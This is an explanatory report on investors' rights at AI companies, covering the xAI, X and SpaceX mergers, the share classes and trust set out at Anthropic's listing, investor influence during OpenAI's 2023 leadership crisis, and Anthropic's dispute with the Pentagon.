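transfer = (reported value of X ÷ reported total) × true total − true value of X

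Suppose xAI really was worth $80 billion but X was worth only $20 billion. The combined company would then have been worth $100 billion, and the 29.2% owned by X's holders would have been worth $29.2 billion. They would have contributed only $20 billion, so about $9.2 billion in value would have passed to them from xAI's holders.

| True value of X | X's holders' part of the combined company | Transfer from xAI's holders |
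|---:|---:|---:|
| $10 billion | $26.3 billion | $16.3 billion |
| $20 billion | $29.2 billion | $9.2 billion |
| $33 billion | $33 billion | None |
| $45 billion | $36.5 billion | −$8.5 billion |

A merger can also create value that neither company had alone. X gave xAI data and a way to reach users, according to Dawn's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal as Musk looks to unify*. If X was worth $20 billion, these benefits had to be worth at least $13 billion for xAI's holders to break even.

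Musk's gain or loss depended on how much of each company he owned, and his exact stakes are unclear. If he owned 75% of X and 50% of xAI, a transfer of $9.2 billion from xAI's owners to X's owners would have brought him $6.9 billion through X and cost him $4.6 billion through xAI, for a net gain of $2.3 billion. Someone who owned the same percentage of both companies would have broken even.

The same calculation applies to the second merger, except that SpaceX's holders risked overpaying. If SpaceX was worth $1 trillion but xAI only $150 billion, xAI's holders would have received 20% of a combined $1.15 trillion, or $230 billion. SpaceX's holders, including Musk, would have given up $80 billion.

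The $250 billion valuation of xAI was open to doubt. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI as having billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX's AI division had an operating loss of $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million, while its internet business made an operating profit of $1.2 billion. The merger also exposed SpaceX's shareholders to lawsuits over sexualised images made with Grok, including one by the city of Baltimore that named SpaceX itself as a defendant.

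SpaceX's accounts do not help establish whether it paid the right price for xAI. Because Musk controlled both companies, SpaceX recorded xAI's assets at their existing book values and added no goodwill, which normally shows how much a buyer paid above the value of the assets. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that SOC Investment Group, which owned no SpaceX stock, complained that the filing did not discuss whether xAI's assets had lost value.

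xAI's valuation affected Musk's pay as well. In November 2025 xAI promised him shares that he would earn as its valuation passed a series of targets. He met the first target before the merger and received the equivalent of 25.2 million SpaceX shares, worth about $2.7 billion at the merger price. In March 2026 SpaceX replaced the whole award with the same total number of shares, each carrying ten votes. He can vote them immediately, but to keep them he must also get SpaceX to build very large data centres in space.

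### Who approved the deals

An xAI investor told Reuters that Musk did not ask investors to approve the merger with X. Under Nevada law, a shareholder with most of a company's votes can normally approve a merger in writing, without a meeting. Musk could therefore have given shareholder approval alone at both companies. It is not publicly known whether the minority shareholders of either company had independent advisers.

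The contract for the second merger states that xAI's sole director found the terms fair. Each company had its own law firm (Berg, 2026, *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*). However, a company's lawyers take instructions from its management, so neither firm represented minority shareholders.

SpaceX had more directors, but at least one, Antonio Gracias, had a financial interest in both companies. His investment firm, Valor, owned shares in SpaceX and had invested in xAI. By January 2026, Valor had also agreed to lease computing equipment to an xAI subsidiary for payments totalling about $13.6 billion. The merger made those payments safer because SpaceX was richer than xAI. It is unclear whether Gracias took part in the decision, or whether SpaceX used a committee of independent directors, obtained an outside opinion on the price or asked its minority shareholders to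 vote.

SpaceX probably did not need a shareholder vote to buy xAI, because it made the purchase through subsidiaries and Texas law does not require shareholders to approve issuing shares that the charter already authorises. The deal increased SpaceX's shares by more than a fifth, so Nasdaq's rules would probably have required a vote if SpaceX had been listed, but Musk could have won that vote with his own shares. The companies signed the contract on 31 January and completed the merger two days later, which left opponents almost no time to ask a court to stop it.

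Tesla, which was already listed, did ask its shareholders about investing in xAI. In November 2025 they cast about 1.06 billion votes for a non-binding proposal and 916 million against, with 473 million abstentions. Under Tesla's rules, abstentions count as votes against, so the proposal failed. Tesla invested two months later anyway. Tesla also supplied xAI. According to SpaceX's filing, xAI bought $506 million of Tesla's Megapack batteries in 2025, while Fortune (2026) gives Tesla's figure as $430 million.

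The D&O Diary's *The SpaceX xAI Merger* (2026) cites Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine's view that a merger of two listed companies under Musk's control would ordinarily involve independent directors, outside advisers and a shareholder vote. He expected that even then "someone would probably own the shares, dislike the merger, and sue." Musk's companies have since begun to use some of these safeguards. In October 2026, after Musk called a merger of SpaceX and Tesla a good idea, both boards formed special committees, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*.

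### Suing over the price

An investor who thinks a controlling shareholder has set an unfair price can sue for breach of duty. The chances of success depend heavily on where the company is incorporated.

Delaware courts usually defer to directors. But when a controlling shareholder is on both sides of a deal, a court can apply a test called entire fairness, which requires the defendants to prove that both the price and the process were fair. To judge the process, the court considers who proposed the deal, who negotiated it, and whether the controller withheld information from the directors.

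On 25 March 2025, three days before X and xAI merged, Delaware made this test easier to avoid. In most deals, the controller can now avoid it if either a committee of independent directors or a majority of the disinterested votes cast approves the terms, but a buyout of the minority requires both approvals.

Musk has passed the fairness test before. In 2016 Tesla paid about $2.6 billion in shares for SolarCity, a solar company that Musk chaired, and Tesla shareholders sued. The Delaware Court of Chancery ruled in 2022 that he had been too involved in the deal process but that the price was fair. The test does not guarantee that investors will win, but it did make Musk defend the price in court with evidence.

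xAI and X were Nevada corporations, as Davis notes, so their investors would have had a harder case. In *Guzman v. Johnson* (2021), the Nevada Supreme Court held that directors do not have to prove a deal fair merely because they have a personal interest in it. To win damages from them, a shareholder must show a breach of duty that involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. Proof that X was worth $20 billion instead of $33 billion would not be enough.

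Nevada further narrowed the duties of controlling shareholders in May 2025. Their main duty is now to avoid using undue influence to make a director or officer breach a duty for the controller's benefit. That rule is hard to apply to xAI, whose controller was apparently also its only director.

SpaceX was a Delaware company until February 2024, when it moved to Texas. Two weeks earlier, a Delaware judge had cancelled Musk's Tesla pay package, which the state's Supreme Court restored in December 2025. Texas law protects a deal that is fair to the company, or that informed, disinterested directors or shareholders approve in good faith, even if a director has an interest in it. In *Ritchie v. Rupe* (2014), the Texas Supreme Court refused to recognise a general claim for the oppression of minority shareholders.

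After its listing, SpaceX also required shareholders to own at least 3% of its stock, worth about $53 billion at the listing price, to sue on the company's behalf. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* reports that SpaceX's terms also ban class actions, and that lawyers expect challenges to them.

### Court valuation and refusing more money

A shareholder who objects to a merger can often demand the fair value of its shares in cash instead of accepting the terms. This right is called appraisal in Delaware and dissenters' rights in Nevada. The shareholder does not have to prove wrongdoing. In Nevada, the company first pays what it considers the fair value, and a court sets the amount if the two sides cannot agree.

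If xAI was worth $80 billion and X $20 billion, their merger reduced the value of a 1% stake in xAI from $800 million to about $708 million. An investor with that stake could recover the $92 million difference, less legal costs, through a court valuation, but would have to give up its shares and miss any later rise in their price.

Investors may also have waived this right by contract. Venture contracts often oblige minority holders to support a sale that the board and a majority of shareholders approve, and to waive court valuation. In *Manti v. Authentix* (2021), Delaware's Supreme Court upheld such a waiver by sophisticated investors. xAI's contracts with its investors are not public. SpaceX's investors generally had no right to a court valuation, because SpaceX did not merge into another company.

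xAI's staff had a simpler way out. In the second merger, eligible employees and other service providers could take $75.46 in cash for each common or series A share. Investors who did not work for xAI received only SpaceX stock.

Outside investors could also have put pressure on Musk by refusing to invest again, because xAI needed a great deal of money. In June 2025 it borrowed $5 billion, most of it at a fixed rate of 12.5%. But Musk could also turn to his other companies. SpaceX bought about 31% of xAI's series D preferred stock, and Tesla provided about a tenth of the $20 billion series E round. Many outside investors would therefore have had to refuse for this to work, and instead they kept investing at higher prices.

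### Why most investors went along

Outside investors do not appear to have sued over either merger, although a demand for a court valuation might attract little publicity. Tesla shareholders sued Musk in Delaware in June 2024, but over xAI's creation rather than its mergers. They alleged that he had founded a competing AI company and diverted talent and resources to it from Tesla.

Investors in other AI companies have sued over deals. Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'* describes a lawsuit by two former shareholders of Groq, an AI chip company. They accuse its directors of handing its technology and engineers to Nvidia without a shareholder vote or a proper effort to get the best price.

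xAI's investors had less to complain about because the value of their shares kept rising. Each xAI share became about 0.72 SpaceX shares after SpaceX split its stock in May 2026. At SpaceX's listing price of $135, that was worth about $96.70.

| xAI series | Price paid | Multiple at the SpaceX merger | Multiple at SpaceX's listing price |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| B | $11.97 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| C | $21.65 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
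| D | $36.56 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| E | $75.46 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Even a $9.2 billion transfer to X's holders would have reduced the value of a series C investor's stake by only about 11%. xAI's investors still gained, which shows why an investor might not want to spend years in court against Musk, on whom the share price depended. The terms could still have been unfair, since a better split would have made xAI's investors even richer.

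Series E holders, the last to invest in xAI, had the weakest reason to welcome the second merger. They gave up their preferred stock's priority in payment and received SpaceX stock worth exactly what they had paid, if SpaceX was worth $1 trillion. If SpaceX had been worth only $800 billion, and xAI $250 billion, their new shares would have been worth about 16% less than they had paid.

Many investors also owned shares on both sides of a merger. Davis lists the venture firm Sequoia as a minority holder of both X and xAI, and Fidelity and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz as minority holders of both xAI and SpaceX. Suppose a fund owned 1% of X and 0.5% of xAI. If $9.2 billion in value moved from xAI's shareholders to X's, the fund would have gained $92 million through X and lost $46 million through xAI. A fund with the opposite holdings would have had a net loss of $46 million, but might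 still have accepted it to keep its place in Musk's next funding round.

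## What happens to investors' rights at a stock market listing

xAI's investors lost their preferred stock when SpaceX bought the company. Investors in a successful start-up more often give it up when the company first sells shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO). Most of the rights they negotiated end on the same day, and the company usually adopts a new charter.

### The usual sequence

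A private company's charter normally specifies which listings will automatically convert its preferred stock into common stock. Under the National Venture Capital Association's (NVCA) model charter, all of it converts if the company raises at least a set sum at or above a set price per share. Otherwise, conversion requires a vote of the preferred holders, who can withhold consent if they think the price is too low.

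Suppose investors paid $50 a share and the charter set a minimum listing price of $75. They would have to convert their preferred shares into common stock if the company listed at $80, but at $60 the company would need their consent, and they might ask for extra shares in exchange. Some late investors obtain a promise of extra shares in case of a low listing price when they invest. The payments company Square had guaranteed its last private investors stock worth $18.56 for each share they held. It listed in 2015 at $9, so their 9.7 million shares became about 20 million.

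Once the preferred stock is gone, so are its special rights. The private contracts end more unevenly.

| Right | What usually happens at a listing |
|---|---|
| Priority in payment, vetoes | End with the preferred stock |
| Investors' board seat | The right to fill it ends, though the director may stay until the next election |
| Private accounts, observers, option to join later rounds | End under the investors' rights agreement |
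| Company's power to block transfers | Ends, but holders typically agree not to sell for up to 180 days |
| Registration rights | Continue, often for several years |
| Supply, licensing and loan contracts | Continue, unless their own terms say otherwise |

Registration rights let an investor require the company to register the investor's shares for public sale, or to include them when the company sells more of its own. American law generally allows a public sale of shares only if the company has registered them with the regulator or an exemption applies. The rights are most useful to investors whose stakes are too large to sell quickly under the exemptions.

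Investors lose the right to receive the company's private accounts partly because a listed company may not give important news to favoured shareholders first. It can share such news in confidence, but an investor who receives it usually cannot trade the company's shares until the news is public.

### Why investors agree to convert

The right to be paid first is worth little once a company has become far more valuable than it was when the investors bought in. Anthropic's last private investors bought in at a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, and the listing price of $83 a share valued the company at roughly $1.4 trillion. Their priority would have helped them only if Anthropic were later sold at a lower price per share than they had paid. By converting, they gave up that protection for shares they could eventually sell on an exchange.

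Public investors would also pay less for common stock if a lot of preferred stock still ranked ahead of it. Anthropic had raised $141 billion privately, and much of that could have remained as a prior claim on the proceeds if the company were sold. A few funds might have kept a veto over new share issues, making it harder for the company to raise money quickly.

A listing does not require investors to give the founders control. If all shareholders converted to common stock with one vote per share, investors would lose their separate vetoes but keep voting power in proportion to their holdings, which is considerably more than Anthropic's investors accepted.

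### The vote on the founder share

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special class of stock that would give seven co-founders collective control of most shareholder votes, The Information reported. They would control 50.1% of the votes, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026).

Under Delaware law, the board had to propose the new charter and holders of a majority of the voting shares had to approve it. Preferred holders would normally also have voted separately, because standard protective provisions cover charter amendments. Amazon and Google probably had no say because their stock is non-voting. Anthropic issued the founder share in November, so the necessary majorities must have agreed. It is unclear how each class voted, or whether investors received anything specific for their consent.

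The founder share roughly halved the weight of every other vote, so a fund with 4% of the general vote would have dropped to 2%. More importantly, shareholders could no longer form a majority without the founders, because all the other votes together came to 49.9%. Anthropic told prospective buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

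Private investors had reasons to agree anyway. A refusal could have delayed the listing that would let them sell, and they had only ever chosen one of seven directors. They had little reason to expect a lower share price. Lichtenberg cites figures from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years after listing, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

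Those returns help explain why investors tolerate founder control, but they do not show that it makes companies perform better, since founders of the most promising companies are best able to insist on it. Buyers in Anthropic's public offering also tolerated it. According to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), the offering grew from a planned 825 million shares to 980 million, at a price above the announced range of $70 to $78. Anthropic sold about 956 million shares and the seven co-founders sold the rest.

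### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure that separates votes from money almost completely.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders, founders, other private holders | One a share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Full |
| N | Amazon, Google and other strategic investors | None, except where the law requires one | Full |
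| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors, but has no general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Amazon and Google hold their combined 28% stake as Class N shares, so they still have no general voting rights. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund received roughly another 5% in the same class.

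The seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up roughly 10% of the company. If a third of all shares are non-voting, these holdings add about seven percentage points to the 50.1% of the general vote that the founders control through the founder share, so they would cast about 57% of that vote when they agree.

### How the founders vote and when their control ends

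According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the company that holds the founder share has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic still describes as a co-founder, is not a member (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*), so he has no part in deciding how the company votes its share.

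Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without diluting the 50.1%. Each founder has pledged to donate 80% of their own stock, but could sell or give away 98% and keep a say in the founder share. By that measure, a founder would need to keep only about 4.8 million shares, worth $400 million at the listing price.

If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the founder share's votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A voted 60% to 40% against a merger, the founder share would split the same way and the merger would fail by 60% to 40%. Outside shareholders could therefore decide the outcome when the founders are deadlocked. With seven members voting yes or no, however, a deadlock requires somebody to abstain. Deadlock would become more likely if departures left an even number of members.

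The founder share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained members for 90 days. Until then, its power doesn't shrink as founders leave, so if only three were left, any two of them could direct a majority of Anthropic's general vote.

Even after that, shareholders would gain power slowly. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic's board would then divide into three groups, each serving a three-year term. If each group contained one of the three directors elected by the general vote, shareholders would need two annual elections to replace two of them. The trust would still choose the other four.

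### Who chooses the seven directors

Before the listing, common holders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi. The general vote now decides all three seats, and the founders can win it without anyone else's support. Razavi may have stayed on the board after the preferred stock converted, but private investors could no longer re-elect her against the founders' wishes.

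This change matters most when the founders disagree with the trust's directors. Razavi had held the deciding vote in such disputes while one of the trust's seats was empty. If the founders replaced her with an ally and the seat stayed empty, the board could split three to three. If all seven seats were filled, the trust's four directors would win if they voted together.

Zinner notes, though, that one of the trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement, so the trust may not be free to choose all four directors. The effect depends on who has to approve. If it were the founders, for example, the trust could fill only three of the seven board seats without their agreement.

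The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve renewable one-year terms. Four of the five positions were filled at the listing. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, physicist Christopher Stubbs, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. Popular AI points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so their power lies mainly in choosing directors.

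Anthropic's trustees must tell the board's nominating committee before they appoint a new trustee. The committee can object before the appointment, though notice alone gives it no veto. Daniela Amodei, a founder, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has most of the votes for directors. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board. The trust's power over the board has therefore allowed Amodei to join the committee.

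### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that the founders could overrule the trust if employees joined them. The founders' 50.1% would not be enough by itself. Under Delaware law, a charter amendment has to start with the board, and the trust's directors have a board majority when all their seats are filled. As the only holder of Class T, the trust would also vote separately on an amendment that harmed its special rights. The founders would need a special procedure in the charter or the trust agreement to get past both obstacles.

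The procedure that Morley and colleagues described in 2023 is probably in the trust agreement, since loops did not find it in the September 2026 charter. Because of this procedure, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the company's shareholders opposed. The October prospectus covered what would happen if the trust's special share disappeared. According to KSL, Anthropic said it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

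The new employee stock, Class E, is consistent with Mowshowitz's account. It has no claim on profits and votes only on a short list of matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. Business Standard reported in September that employees would have tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Rijo found that employees lose the stock if they go to work for a competitor. Stock with these terms could serve as a check on changes to the trust, but the cover page of the amended prospectus does not list the matters on which Class E votes.

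Founders and employees therefore both seem likely to have a part in any override, but it is less certain that they could act without other shareholders. Under Anthropic's 2024 charter, one route to changing the trust's powers would eventually have required 85% of all general votes. If that threshold had survived the listing, the founder share would also have needed about 70% of Class A votes, and outside shareholders could probably have blocked the change. If employees' votes replaced those of outside shareholders, as Mowshowitz's reading implies, former private investors lost one of their few powers over the trust.

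An override would probably change or end the trust's powers rather than just reverse a decision by its directors, so the founders might hesitate to use it in an ordinary dispute. They would also have to persuade employees, who depend on the founders for their jobs but may have joined Anthropic for its mission. KSL reported that Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions if the trust lost its share.

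### What SpaceX's listing left to xAI's investors

Former xAI investors exchanged their preferred stock for SpaceX shares four months before SpaceX listed. The listing gave them a public market for those shares, but it did not create a body like Anthropic's trust that could choose directors independently of Elon Musk.

xAI's investors also had less access to the courts. SpaceX requires shareholders to own 3% of its stock to sue on the company's behalf. xAI's holders together received about 20% of SpaceX in the merger, so one of them would have needed more than 15% of xAI to sue alone. At Anthropic, shareholders with $2 million of stock, about 24,000 shares at the listing price, can sue over how directors balance profit against the company's public purpose.

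### Where the power went

Anthropic's listing moved voting power from private investors to the founders, who gained a majority of the general vote and control of the board seat that investors had filled. The trust kept its right to elect four directors, but the founders may now find it easier to change the trust.

The public gained regular financial accounts, shares it can sell at any time and a cheaper route to court. Private investors who kept their stock share these benefits, and the freedom to sell may be the most useful. A fund that could once question Anthropic's managers in private but needed permission to sell its shares can now sell them freely once any temporary ban on sales expires. If enough funds sold, the share price could fall, which could worry the founders even though they cannot be outvoted.

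Strategic investors gave up the least. Amazon and Google had no general voting rights, and their supply and financing contracts continued after the listing. According to Amazon's quarterly report, quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, its remaining $15 billion commitment expires 30 months after a "liquidity event". If the listing counts as one, Anthropic has until May 2029 to meet Amazon's conditions and draw the money.

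## What investors did when leadership was in dispute

Investors' formal rights matter most when a company's leaders disagree with investors or with one another. Such disputes have become public at least three times at AI developers. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. A year later, investors in a Chinese start-up began arbitration against its co-founder, who had since started Moonshot AI. In 2026, some of Anthropic's investors urged it to settle a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

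### What OpenAI's investors could veto in 2023

Microsoft had the most money at stake when the board dismissed Altman. Its three investment agreements entitled it to up to $20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion of OpenAI's profits, according to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw), a January 2026 ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. These limits add up to the $92 billion that Fortune reported in 2023.

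Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and "zero voting rights", as its executive Michael Wetter later testified, but it had a veto. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit, describes a June 2019 OpenAI memo that gave investors approval rights over "Major Decisions". These included changes to the company's structure, payments to investors, and any merger or dissolution. Approval had to come from investors who had contributed more than half of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so the other investors could not approve anything without it.

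Microsoft's reported veto rights did not cover dismissing the chief executive, which was the nonprofit board's decision. Microsoft could probably have blocked a merger with Anthropic, however. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, said in a deposition that the board briefly discussed one that weekend.

### From the dismissal to Altman's return

Sutskever prepared a report for the other directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the trial that Sutskever and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, then voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman.

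OpenAI's board told Mira Murati, its choice as interim chief executive, about its decision to fire Sam Altman the night before it told him. On Friday 17 November 2023, she called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Microsoft's contracts let it place 20 of its employees at OpenAI, but this gave it no warning of the directors' discussions. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned within hours, and so did several researchers.

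On Saturday, major investors pressed the board to reverse its decision, according to Clark, Mascarenhas and Gardizy's *If Sam Altman Returns to OpenAI, Board Will Go*. Microsoft was also preparing an alternative. That evening Nadella forwarded Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, who said the company had done the legal work for a new subsidiary and could file the papers Monday morning. Microsoft estimated that taking on OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, or about $32 million for each of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, because it would have to match their pay and unvested equity. The total was nearly twice what Microsoft had promised to invest in OpenAI.

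The board did not give in, and by Sunday it had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Nadella then announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and his colleagues.

On Monday, November 20, 2023, OpenAI employees published a letter threatening to join Sam Altman and Greg Brockman at Microsoft unless OpenAI's directors resigned and reinstated Altman. More than 700 eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone.

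Employees also had a more immediate financial reason to want Altman back. According to press reports at the time, Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a tender offer for their holdings that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The crisis put that sale in doubt, and it did not go ahead until early 2024, after he had returned.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. It consisted of Bret Taylor, a technology executive; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors to keep his seat.

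### Why a lawsuit looked weak

*OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing* (Tong, Hu and Godoy) reported on the Monday after Altman was fired that some investors were taking legal advice. Venture firms feared their stakes would become worthless if Altman went to Microsoft, according to *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023). No investor is known to have sued.

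Investors would have faced several obstacles in a lawsuit. The directors owed their duties to the nonprofit and its mission, and the subsidiary's investors had signed agreements accepting that the mission came before their returns. Courts also give directors wide freedom to dismiss a chief executive, even when the decision turns out badly, unless they act in bad faith, have a conflict of interest or fail to inform themselves. The investors' best argument might have been that the board acted hastily, but haste alone would not have made the nonprofit's directors answerable to them.

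A court might also have taken months to rule on a lawsuit by the investors, while staff were threatening to leave within days. The threat of a lawsuit may still have worried the directors, who would have had to defend themselves, but there is little evidence that it changed their minds.

### Separating investors' influence from employees'

The order of events suggests that investors could not have forced Altman's return by themselves. They pressed the board on Saturday, and it responded by hiring a different chief executive. The board gave way only after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Sutskever testified that he reversed his position, a decision he called "a Hail Mary", because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

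Staff had also begun to threaten resignation before Microsoft publicly offered them jobs. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would quit. Nadella testified that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from joining Google or Musk's xAI, or starting their own company, Courthouse News reported.

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees made it much easier for them to carry out their threat to resign. An employee who resigned alone would have given up unvested equity and access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft was preparing to match the equity, and it already had a licence to the technology and enough computers to run it. California law, which voids most non-compete agreements, let employees move at once. Without the offer, many might still have signed the letter threatening to leave, but the board would have had more reason to doubt that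 they would all go.

If OpenAI's staff had moved to Microsoft, Microsoft would have had the people it most wanted as well as its licence, while the venture funds would have been left with shares in a company with hardly any employees. Microsoft's offer to hire the staff therefore threatened the other investors as well as the board, and gave those investors a stronger reason to demand Altman's return.

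### What Microsoft wanted from the new board

While Altman negotiated his return, he asked Microsoft's executives by text message about possible directors. The texts first became public with the candidates' names blacked out. GeekWire later reported most of the names from a fuller version introduced at the trial.

Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He testified that he objected because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who later became a director. Smith called Summers "too risky", but Altman accepted him after asking whether Microsoft could "live with it".

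Microsoft had influence but no veto. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The board was legally free to ignore them, but Altman had good reason to please an investor that was offering jobs to his whole staff, and the outgoing directors had little bargaining power left.

Musk's lawyers asked Nadella why he had not suggested anyone with a background in AI safety for OpenAI's board. He replied that he did not think safety was the problem, and that OpenAI needed a board mature enough to keep it from blowing up. According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, had led to Altman's dismissal. The crisis is therefore weak evidence of what investors would do if a board dismissed a chief executive for releasing a dangerous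 model.

After the episode, investors told Altman that they never again wanted the nonprofit's board to be able to endanger their money, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft gained its observer seat within weeks, and within a year investors in OpenAI's next large funding round had made their money conditional on a restructuring.

### Other evidence from Musk's lawsuit

The court documents also show Microsoft influencing OpenAI when its leadership was not in dispute, mostly through the prospect of more investment. Murati testified that in 2022 Altman told her OpenAI had to reach $100 million in revenue to keep Microsoft investing. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales operation. In January 2023 Altman asked Nadella when he wanted OpenAI to introduce a paid version of ChatGPT, and Nadella replied that sooner was best. The paid version went on sale on 1 February, although Altman had already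 been hoping to have it ready by the end of January.

Microsoft used its formal veto to much greater effect in 2025. Wetter testified that Microsoft's right to approve "Major Decisions" covered OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation. That right gave Microsoft at least part of its power to block the restructuring, at a time when SoftBank's money depended on completing it.

Microsoft and OpenAI then had to agree what share of the new corporation Microsoft would get for its old rights. Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. A low valuation could give Microsoft a larger share because its returns were capped. If its capped rights were worth $50 billion, they would equal a third of a $150 billion company but about 14% of a $353 billion one. The companies agreed on 32.5% before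 dilution.

These documents are a partial record, because Musk's side chose the exhibits to support its case. The court never decided whether Microsoft had acted wrongly. In January 2026 the judge found enough evidence for a jury to consider whether Microsoft had knowingly helped OpenAI's leaders breach their duties. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its advisory verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the jurors therefore did not decide the question about Microsoft.

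### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over a contract worth about $200 million, or roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February 2026, Dario Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

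In response, on 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain and told all federal agencies to stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

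Anthropic's investors had no known right to decide which customers it served or on what terms. Amazon could probably have raised its concerns under its consultation rights, but there are no reports that it formally did so. Because Amazon had invested billions, its head had little need of such rights to get a call with Amodei.

Several investors urged Anthropic to settle its dispute with the Pentagon. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026), which drew on seven people familiar with the talks, reported that Amodei had discussed the dispute with Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq had contacted Anthropic's executives, and one source said both firms were discussing possible solutions with other investors. Some investors lobbied people they knew in the Trump administration.

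A settlement did not necessarily mean giving up the limits. The investors told Anthropic they supported the company, and they mainly wanted to prevent a ban on its products at every Pentagon contractor. Some were frustrated with how Amodei had treated officials, and one person called the dispute "an ego and diplomacy problem". OpenAI may have strengthened that view when it signed its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February and said it had kept the same two limits. None of the accounts names a large investor that asked Anthropic to drop either limit.

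Smaller investors disagreed among themselves. Mathews (2026) spoke to six investors for *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. Jacques Tohme of the firm Amerocap said he did not agree with Anthropic's position. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought the dispute would benefit the company, and that Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't. Anthropic had about 270 shareholders besides its largest ones, and some of the six had invested through special-purpose vehicles, so their opinions are weak evidence of what the biggest investors wanted.

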